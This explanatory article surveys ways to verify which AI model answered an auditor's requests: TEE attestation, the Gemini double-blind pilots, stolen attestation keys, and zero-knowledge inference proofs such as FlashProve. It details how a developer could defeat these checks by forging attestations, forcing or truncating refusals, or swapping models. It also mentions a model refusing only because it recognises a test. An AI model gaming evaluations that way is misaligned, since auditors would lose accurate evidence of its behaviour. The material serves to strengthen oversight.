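The device also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites unused parts of their headers, since either side could use these to hide information. It does this with random numbers that both sides help generate.

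A developer's signature covers only the exchanges the developer chooses to record. The device records all traffic through the monitored cables, with times the developer can't backdate. If the developer answered case 417 in another data centre, the auditor's request would either be missing from the record or appear a second time as it was forwarded there. The device can't identify the model, so someone still has to rerun the request to check which model answered. It also can't detect changes the gateway makes to an answer after the device has hashed it, but the auditor can find those by comparing the hash with the answer received.

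The main benefit for an audit is that a checker could sample ordinary customers' requests and rerun them on the committed model. Without using covert accounts, this would directly test whether customers get the model that the auditor tested. But it would also put customers' private text into the checking facility, so the developer would need the customers' permission or very strict limits on what information leaves the facility.

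So far, the device is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that someone guards the building, since a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the device.

The device would be one part of a larger system that Cankaya proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* for agreements between rival states. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes. Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally below 1%. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, because a cheat could otherwise dismiss it as a malfunction.

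Recomputation is further along. At the May 2026 workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented work on a prototype that handles the differences between runs. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototype verification systems. Many of the approaches discussed weren't ready for large-scale use.

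## Signing from inside attested hardware

Attested hardware is meant to prevent the developer from signing a false answer, whereas recomputation can expose one only after it is signed. The serving software creates its signing key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the chip, then shows which software the TEE has loaded and which public key that software created. If the hardware works, only that software can use the private key, so even a developer who owns the server cannot use it to sign a handwritten refusal to case 417.

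### From boot to signed answer

Suppose the developer runs the 1,000-case audit in a TEE.

1. The developer starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, in the processor's protected mode. The processor encrypts everything that the virtual machine keeps in memory. The protected mode also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference, so the owner can't pause the program and edit it.
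2. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the serving program. If $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer, the chip computes $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i))$. The last value, $m$, is the measurement, and a change to any layer changes it.
3. The serving program generates a key pair. The private key $sk$ exists only in the encrypted memory and disappears at shutdown.
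4. The auditor sends a nonce $N$, and the chip signs the attestation with its built-in key: $A = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{chip}},\ m \,\|\, pk \,\|\, N)$.
5. The auditor checks the chip maker's certificate for that key, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked it, compares $m$ with the value for the approved software, and checks the nonce.
6. The auditor encrypts the test cases so that only the TEE can read them, and the developer does the same with the model. The serving program decrypts both. It computes the developer's salted commitment from the model's files and stops unless the result is 91bb...a06f.
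7. The model answers case 417.
8. The program signs the response record with $sk$ before the answer leaves the TEE. A regulator can later check the record with $pk$, $pk$ with $A$, and $A$ with the chip maker's certificate.

(A real system would use separate key pairs for encryption and signing, and one attestation can cover both.)

The sixth step is essential because the measurement covers only the software loaded at boot, and the weights are loaded later. Hidden instructions and safety filters must also be in the measured software or the committed files. If the developer puts a filter outside the TEE, any answer the filter rewrites will no longer match its signature.

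The TEE also hides the test cases from the developer during the run, which ordinary encryption can't do. The auditor could then reuse them on the next version of the model.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Software in the main processor's TEE sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. The software checks NVIDIA's certificates and compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The two chips also encrypt the traffic between them. The auditor has to trust two chip makers, and a false attestation from the main processor would also undermine the check on the GPU.

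### What a measurement is worth

A measurement alone can show an auditor that the software is the same as last week's, but not what it does. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, therefore ask for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and so the same measurement. An auditor can compile the code or rely on somebody who has, and one person who publishes a different result is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip makers can rebuild the chips' own firmware, because its source code is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already have to trust the same companies to sign the attestations.

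Approved software can still be unsafe. An operator who can log in remotely can change the program after the chip has measured it. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command line with full rights inside a protected virtual machine. Their design gives the decryption keys only to a program that has passed a separate check, and it disables memory dumps. Ordinary bugs are also a risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review that found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system for running AI features on private messages inside TEEs. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees.

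Trask and colleagues speculate that a TEE would halt immediately if a model under test tampered with its test software, because the hash would no longer match. But a measurement taken when the software loads doesn't detect later tampering, as their own example of a remote login shows. An auditor who tests an agent still needs a recorder that the agent can't reach.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a complete audit around TEEs, using three protocols. Each protocol starts a fresh TEE and shuts it down at the end.

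The first prepares the model. Some TEEs have too little memory for a large model $M$, so the developer encrypts $M$ and sends it to the TEE, which quantizes it into a smaller version $M_q$. The TEE then encrypts $M_q$, returns it to the developer, and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of $M$ and $M_q$.

The second runs the audit. The developer uploads $M_q$, and the auditor uploads its code and data. The TEE runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops malicious code in the model or the tests from interfering with the rest of the system. It then publishes the overall result $R$ in a transparency log, with an attestation that is supposed to tie $R$ to the hashes of the model and the audit.

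The third serves customers. A new TEE downloads the earlier attestations and loads a model only if its hash matches them. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This is the most useful of the three for the hospital chain, which could check that the model answering its nurses is the one the auditor tested. Otherwise, that check requires covert accounts or reruns of customers' requests.

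The design has six security goals:

| Goal | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation contains a hash of the model. |
| Audit verifiability | The attestation contains a hash of the approved test code and data. |
| Confidentiality | Each side encrypts its files with keys that only it and the TEE hold. |
| Transparency | The public log holds digests of the software, model and audit, and anyone can follow the build steps. |
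| Statelessness | Every user session starts with blank memory and no permanent storage, so no prompt carries over to the next. |
| Output verifiability | Every answer to a customer has its own attestation. |

The published pseudocode for the second protocol signs the hashes of the model and the audit but leaves out the result, $R$, which the TEE publishes separately. If a programmer followed it literally, someone could change the result from 94.0% to 95.0% and the attestation would still verify. The text makes clear that the attestation should cover the result, so the fix is to add the hash of $R$ to the signed data.

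Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, quantized to 4 bits, without a GPU. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU. Each setup received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

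| | TEE, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE itself didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The two 4-bit runs differed by 1.2 points, less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap with the GPU run to differences in precision and context size. Many of the lost points came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, the TEE run scored 57.4%.

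By the prices in the table, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU ($2.61 / 0.12 \approx 21.7$). The total is still small. If the 1,000 answers in the running example were 500 tokens each, they would cost $29 on the TEE and 60 cents on the GPU. Speed is a bigger problem, since the answers would take more than three days on the TEE and about 41 minutes on the GPU.

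A more serious weakness is that the auditor tests $M_q$ while the developer may sell $M$. The first protocol proves that $M_q$ came from $M$, but not that both refuse the same requests. If one percentage point matters to a buyer, they should buy the version the auditor tested or ask for an audit of the full model.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. This strengthens the evidence but weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one TEE could leak the model and the tests.

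### An evidence packet for each evaluation

Schnabl and colleagues' TEE asks the chip for a new attestation with every answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the design for assessing funding applications, has the TEE create a signing key for each session. One attestation certifies the key, and the key signs the evaluations. For each application, the TEE assembles and signs an evidence packet:

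$$\mathcal{E} = \{H_{\text{orig}},\ H_{\text{can}},\ H_I,\ H_O,\ \mathcal{M},\ A,\ \tau,\ O\}$$

The first four items in the packet are digests of the submitted file, the cleaned file, the model's complete input and the model's output. $\mathcal{M}$ is the measurement, which in this design also covers the weights, the rubric and the prompt template. The packet ends with the attestation $A$, a trusted timestamp $\tau$ and the output $O$ itself. An auditor could use nearly the same packet for case 417, with the test case in place of the application.

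Anyone who receives the packet can check the setup by comparing the measurement with a public list of approved components, and can check the submitted file and the output by recomputing their digests. They can also trace the attestation to the chip maker's certificate and confirm that the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute.

These checks don't cover the cleaning step, in which the agency removes hidden text, such as instructions to the model to give full marks, before the file enters the TEE. A dishonest agency could also remove a strong paragraph, and all five checks would still pass. To rule this out, an appeals body has to repeat the cleaning and compare the result with $H_{\text{can}}$. An auditor can avoid the problem by putting its test cases in canonical form before the developer is involved.

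Someone also has to maintain the list of approved components. In the design, the agency signs this list, but the paper recommends an independent custodian because an agency that defines the correct setup has a conflict of interest. A developer under audit would have the same conflict. Even if the list is maintained honestly, a badly trained model would produce poor evaluations with valid packets.

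### The pilots with Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has come closest to applying these ideas in a real audit. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used an NVIDIA H100 GPU in protected mode, but neither side risked exposing anything confidential, because the model (GPT-2) and the data (five rows from a biology dataset) were both public.

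In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had used the method with a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One evaluator, Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, used prompts from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in the local context. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

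In a real evaluation, each side may also have secret code that the other can't inspect. OpenMined's software lets each side black out parts of its code, then verifies that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. The code runs only after both sides approve it. The only extra power the TEE's host has is to switch it off.

Trask and colleagues disclose three ways the pilot fell short of this plan. Some of Google's code used private functions, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody had fully checked. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds, because the build process uses secret signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

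Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud, part of the unchecked code and the verification. If Google was honest, the pilot protected both the prompts and the weights from accidental leaks, which was its main purpose. The pilot is weak evidence that Google couldn't have substituted another model, because an outsider would have had to rely on Google to detect the substitution. Independent verification and reproducible builds would make this evidence considerably stronger, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on these problems. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

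For open models, companies already sell something closer to the signed records auditors need. Phala, which hosts models in TEEs, advertises a signature on every response from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model running on an attested H200 GPU. Third parties can verify these signatures, which use the standard ECDSA scheme, but an auditor would still need to check what each one covers. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for private AI services on commercially available TEEs.

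### Speed and size on GPUs

GPUs remove most of the slowdown in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, but the remaining overhead varies widely. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 and found a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran with GLM-5.1, an open model of about 744 billion parameters. On eight H200 GPUs, protected mode slowed normal operation by only 6.7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the test platform, so it has an interest in a low figure. They explain that the GPU computes at almost full speed, while encryption slows its communication with the main processor. A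 small model finishes each step quickly, so it probably spends a larger share of its time on communication.

Pour Demain also attached a tool that copies the model's activations, which lets an auditor study the model's internals without receiving its weights. This raised the slowdown to about 33%, mainly because the tool makes the main processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time. An audit can tolerate this slowdown because it needs far fewer answers than a commercial service.

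Memory is a harder limit. Eight H200s hold about 1.1 terabytes, enough for GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter, whereas Schnabl and colleagues described a single GPU as the limit in 2025. But *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of the May workshop, says that current systems generally aren't practical for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such models need many attested machines connected by encrypted links, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

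### Stolen attestation keys

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server can steal that key. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, extracted secret keys from the newest Intel and AMD systems. According to The Hacker News (2025), some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's protection, so an attacker can run AI workloads outside any TEE while claiming they run inside one.

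Two other attacks had appeared weeks earlier. WireTap obtained an attestation key from SGX, an older Intel TEE, and Battering RAM gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD machines. Both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple, though the attacker also has to compromise the core of the server's operating system.

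SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are designed to prevent. Buyers can reasonably accept this limit if they know about it, but it is easy to miss. A year after TEE.fail, Trask and colleagues still write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. Their pilot ran on Intel's TDX, one of the systems that TEE.fail broke.

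With a stolen key, a developer can forge an attestation for case 417. It copies the measurement $m$ of the approved software, generates its own key pair $(sk', pk')$ on an ordinary computer, and computes

$$A' = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{chip}},\ m \,\|\, pk' \,\|\, N)$$

The certificate is genuine, the measurement is correct and the nonce is fresh, so the auditor accepts $pk'$. The developer can now sign any answer it likes, including a handwritten refusal. The auditor also encrypts its 1,000 tests for a TEE that doesn't exist, so the developer can read them all. The chip maker could revoke the stolen key only if it learned of the theft.

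### When the audited company owns the data centre

A bank that rents a protected server worries mostly about hackers and dishonest employees of the cloud company. To attack the server physically, they would have to get past the guards and avoid being noticed. The cloud company itself has little to gain from attacking a customer and would lose business if anyone found out. In this situation, Intel and AMD can reasonably leave physical security to the building's owner.

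An auditor may need protection from the developer that owns the data centre. That developer employs the security staff, controls the operating system, can take a server apart whenever it likes and can practise on identical machines. It can use one stolen key to forge many attestations, so it doesn't have to repeat the attack for each audit. Attested hardware therefore gives the weakest protection when a developer runs its own servers, which is when the auditor needs it most.

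The auditor can reduce the risk by running the audit in a data centre that belongs to neither side and accepting attestations only from specific chips there. The developer's weights would still be encrypted, and the developer would have to recruit someone on site to steal a key. The host should have no stake in the result, which rules out some large cloud companies because they have invested in AI developers.

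If the weights can't leave the developer's building, the auditor can ask for the server to be sealed in an enclosure that records any attempt to open it. Researchers at the workshop presented ways to detect tampering from the hardware's physical properties. The organisers expect attestation alone to be insufficient against a state that controls the data centre, and suggest adding outside measurements such as power consumption.

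An auditor can also guard against forged attestations by recomputing a random sample of the answers in a second TEE, from a different chip maker and in a different building. A forged attestation doesn't change which tokens the committed model would produce from an agreed seed, so a developer that substituted answers would have to steal keys from both systems to hide the substitution.

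## Proving that a committed model produced the output

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a file that the developer attaches to each answer. Anyone can use it to check that the committed weights give that answer to that prompt, without seeing the weights or trusting the machine that ran them. The method therefore works even when the developer won't share its weights so that outsiders can rerun the answers, or when it owns the data centre and can attack the attested hardware inside.

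### What the developer proves

Let $W$ be the model's weights, $r$ a secret random number and $F$ the exact procedure for running the model.

1. The developer publishes a commitment $C = \mathrm{Com}(W, r)$, which fixes the weights and hides them.
2. The auditor sends a prompt $x$, and the developer computes the answer $y = F(W, x)$.
3. The developer computes a proof $\pi$ that it knows a $W$ and an $r$ for which both equations hold.
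4. Anyone who has $C$, $x$, $y$ and $\pi$ runs a verification program, which returns yes or no.

A server can sign any text as the answer to case 417, including a refusal that someone wrote by hand. But the developer has no practical way to prove that the committed model produced that refusal unless the model would have written the same one. The proof uses no signing key, so there is none for the developer to misuse or a thief to steal. The developer should still sign and log $C$, or it could later deny that $C$ stands for model-3.2.

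*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that proofs would also benefit developers by protecting their models from insiders and from tampering after release.

### How a short proof can check a long calculation

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, the inputs are 2 and 4, and the developer claims that $3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26$. Many proof systems check such claims with a method called sumcheck. It draws one line through the weights, $w(t) = 3 + 2t$, and another through the inputs, $a(t) = 2 + 2t$, so that $t = 0$ gives the first pair and $t = 1$ gives the second. The developer multiplies the lines and sends the result:

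$$p(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t^2$$

The checker confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. It then picks a random $t$, say 7, and asks for the two lines' values at that point, which are 17 and 16. Their product is 272, which matches $p(7)$. A developer that claimed 27 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of $t$. With about $2^{124}$ values to choose from, the checker would almost certainly pick one where the quadratics differ and detect the false claim.

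Each round of this game halves the length of a longer list, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds. The developer can also replace the live checker by deriving each $t$ from a hash of everything it has sent so far, because in practice it can't steer the hash. The proof is then a file that a regulator can check in 2029.

The value $w(7) = 17$ comes with evidence that it matches the commitment, but it also reveals something about the weights. If a second proof revealed $w(8) = 19$, anyone could draw the line through the two points and recover the weights, 3 and 5. A zero-knowledge system prevents this by mixing random numbers into the values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast system that doesn't yet do this, and estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Proving the answers in about nineteen audits like the running example would therefore be enough to reveal them.

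The checker uses exact arithmetic, so the model must too. Proof systems replace the floating-point model with one that uses whole numbers, and replace steps such as exponentials with lookups in fixed tables.

### How the cost fell

South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations in 2024, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A developer would prove that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on a public dataset, and a relying party would check one certificate instead of repeating the test. Luck and colleagues' attacks show why the dataset should not be known in advance. At the time, generating proofs for large models took far too long for the method to be practical.

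| System | Model | What it took | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | 2.6 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 0.02 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24,576 tokens in 223 seconds | 110 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 44 |

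The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic, which built FlashProve, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The other figures come from Solberg. The hardware varies and Sable doesn't hide the weights, so the table is not a precise ranking. But a faster graphics card can't explain a gap of more than 5,000 times between two systems on the same model.

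Companies are also competing in this field. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Lagrange Labs and several universities for proving a language model's inference from end to end. Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August. According to Infobae, it reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't published its code. The company calls its benchmarks alpha results, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes.

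### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture.

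The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on the test machine. One commitment covers 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, before the developer has to commit again. To prove a batch, the program streams the weights through one H100 graphics processor a layer at a time, so the entire model doesn't have to fit in GPU memory, but the machine needs 260 to 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

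The checker downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request. Verification takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and needs no GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

If each of the auditor's 1,000 requests fills FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, the proofs cost the developer about 2.6 GPU-hours:

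$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}024}{110 \times 3{,}600} \approx 2.6$$

The 1,000 proofs take up 19 GB, and checking them one after another takes 4.7 hours. A single thread needs 21 seconds per proof, so 24 threads that each check a different proof would finish in about 15 minutes, if memory allows.

An audit can easily bear these costs, but ordinary traffic can't. Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the popular serving program vLLM needs to process the same text. A developer that wanted to prove a billion requests of this length a day would need about 108,000 H100s running constantly. (The comparison is with reading a prompt. Writing an answer is slower per token, so the ratio would probably look better for a service that mostly writes.)

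Spot checks would greatly reduce the compute needed. A random sample of 60 answers fits into three batches and takes about 11 minutes on one H100. As with recomputation, this sample would probably expose a developer that substituted 5% of the answers, but the developer has to commit to all its answers first.

### One token or the whole answer

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after everything else in the window. The proof treats the earlier tokens as given. If the answer to case 417 is 500 tokens long, the developer would need 500 proofs to prove every token this way. An audit with 1,000 such answers would need 500,000 proofs, which would take about 1,300 GPU-hours and 9.4 terabytes.

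Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a second mode checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, and that Anthropic's researchers measured no difference in speed. But this mode accepts some tokens that the model didn't rank highest, and a single early token can determine whether the reply is a refusal. If "I" and "Subject" score almost equally as the reply's first word, the check might accept either, and the developer could pick the one that leads to a refusal.

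FlashProve also can't check random sampling, so the auditor in the running example would have to replace the temperature of 1.0 with a setting that always picks the most likely token. This changes what the audit measures. Suppose a model always refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and refuses each of the other 100 with a probability of 60%. It scores 96% on average with random sampling. Without random sampling, it could refuse all 1,000 and score 100%, even though customers who use the normal settings would still get an average of 40 harmful answers from the same requests.

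A developer could also cheat by cutting an answer short. Solberg notes that FlashProve's check accepts a truncated reply as a shorter reply. For example, a developer could deliver "I can't encourage phishing" and drop the email that followed. The auditor could probably prevent this by also demanding a default proof for the next position, showing that the model's top choice there was the token that ends a reply.

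The window is a tighter limit. The settings for case 417 allow an answer of 800 tokens, which leaves only 224 for the system prompt and the request. Long conversations and most agent tests wouldn't fit.

### Which model the proof describes

Customers normally use a floating-point model, but FlashProve proves a statement about its integer version. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's top choices, and no reply matched at every position. Ticong points out that this reveals a compatibility problem and doesn't indicate that anyone substituted a model.

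The two models could still behave alike in most ways that a buyer cares about, despite zero matches out of 192. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout ($0.932^{50} \approx 0.03$). The hospital chain can't assume that the models behave alike, however. It needs to know whether they refuse the same requests, which word-by-word agreement on Wikipedia articles doesn't show.

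A developer could serve the integer model during the audit and the floating-point model to everyone else. Every proof would verify, but the score would be for a model that no customer uses. It would be better to give customers the integer model too. Solberg built Sable to do this, with serving software that computes exactly the function in the proof. It generates text about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for single requests and 79% as fast for batches of 32. Sable also proves the whole reply, including where it stops, and checks random sampling against a seed derived from the client's nonce. These features fill most of the gaps in FlashProve that matter to an auditor, but so far only for open models.

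Sable's integer version loses some accuracy. On two Qwen3 models, it stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics. A shift of that size in the refusal rate could determine whether the hospital chain buys the model, so the developer would have to finalize the integer version before the audit and sell that same version afterwards.

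*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves the serving software unchanged. The server records its intermediate results as it generates output, commits to them, and later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct within normal rounding error. Song, an independent researcher, also argues that an honest server will sometimes be unable to produce a strict integer proof because rounding changed the result of a close decision, and that outsiders can learn something about the model's hidden values from each failure.

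However, at the default settings, the check in Song's design can accept an answer in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A developer could use this tolerance to force a refusal by starting the answer to case 417 with "I can't help with" and letting the committed model continue. The model will probably finish the sentence as a refusal. If the reply is 20 tokens long and the forced opening takes up four, only 20% of the tokens break the rule. Lowering the limit on rule-breaking tokens to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a refusal of 60 tokens would still pass. Song designed the limits to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and they make sense for that purpose. They are less suited to an audit, where the developer would willingly run the full computation and change only the first four words.

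### The verifier that people would run

Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The release includes a Lean verifier that accepts only statements the security theorem covers. Because that verifier is slow, the release also includes a fast one in C++, and the timings above are for the C++ version. The two agreed on every test proof, but the security guarantee doesn't cover the C++ code. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and someone has to compare them by hand.

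A relying party should care most about bugs in the verifier, because a faulty verifier could approve a forged refusal. A faulty prover could leak the developer's weights, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer. An auditor can run the fast program on all 1,000 answers and the slow one on the few that would change a decision, such as those that lift the score over 95%.

The time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the developer's weights. Infobae notes that Anthropic left that risk out of this version.

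According to its code repository, FlashProve is an unmaintained research artifact. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. An auditor who asks for these proofs in a contract today therefore can't expect a developer of a closed model to have them ready.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

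*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The server puts the intermediate values of its calculation into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker then picks random paths through the network, and the server reveals the values along them, with proof that they match the root, so the checker can test whether each value follows from the ones before. In tests on Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

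Checking random paths is a good way to catch widespread cheating, but if a developer needs to falsify only one path in 10,000, a sample of 50 will almost always miss it. The openings can also expose parts of the model, since a checker needs the weights used to compute a value in order to recompute it. A developer would have to consider this exposure before agreeing to thousands of openings.

In another approach, the server runs the model on encrypted input and can't read the prompt. The client adds a few tokens for which it already knows the real model's output. A server that swaps in a cheaper model will probably get them wrong because it can't tell which tokens are the test. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B, a protocol of this kind was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method. The encryption would also keep the auditor's test cases secret, which none of the proofs above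 can do. But the known outputs have to come from someone with the real model. For a closed model, that means the developer, who could supply outputs from the substitute instead.

The client can also do part of the work itself. *Maverick* (2026), a proposal that shares its name with Meta's model, bases private and verifiable inference on delegating the matrix-vector multiplications, the heaviest part of the calculation. A classic trick shows why a client can check such work cheaply. Let $M$ be one of the model's weight matrices, and suppose the server claims that $b = Ma$. The client picks a secret random vector $v$ and computes $s = v^{\mathsf{T}} M$ once, in advance. For every later product it checks only that

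$$v^{\mathsf{T}} b = s\,a$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million, and a wrong $b$ almost never passes.

The client needs the weights to prepare $s$, so this simple version works only for open models. Even if the developer supplied $s$, a client that saw the inputs and outputs of 5,000 independent products could solve for the whole matrix. Delegation therefore suits a hospital that runs an open model on rented computers whose owner it doesn't trust, but it does little for an auditor of a closed model.

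### Filters, missing proofs and poor tests

An inference proof covers only the model, but customers buy a product that includes other software. Suppose the developer runs a filter that catches 40 of the 60 phishing emails the model wrote and sends refusals instead. The product then refuses 98% of the requests, but the developer can't prove those 40 refusals because the committed model didn't produce them. It can prove the original emails and accept a score of 94%, or send the refusals without proofs. The auditor could ask for a proof of the model's original answer and a signed record of what the filter did to it. The relying party would then have to trust the developer's signature for the filter.

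Hidden instructions are part of the prompt $x$, so a checker who doesn't know them can't verify the proof. The developer has to either disclose them, or commit to them and use a system that keeps them secret, as Song proposes.

Missing proofs can distort the score as timeouts can, because a developer could selectively withhold proofs and blame a software crash. The auditor should therefore announce before the run that an answer without a proof counts as a failure to refuse.

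Proofs for all 1,000 answers wouldn't make the tests any better. If the developer trained the model on a stolen copy of the suite, the committed weights still produce the refusals, and every proof is valid. The proofs are also valid if the model refuses case 417 only because it recognises that it is being tested.
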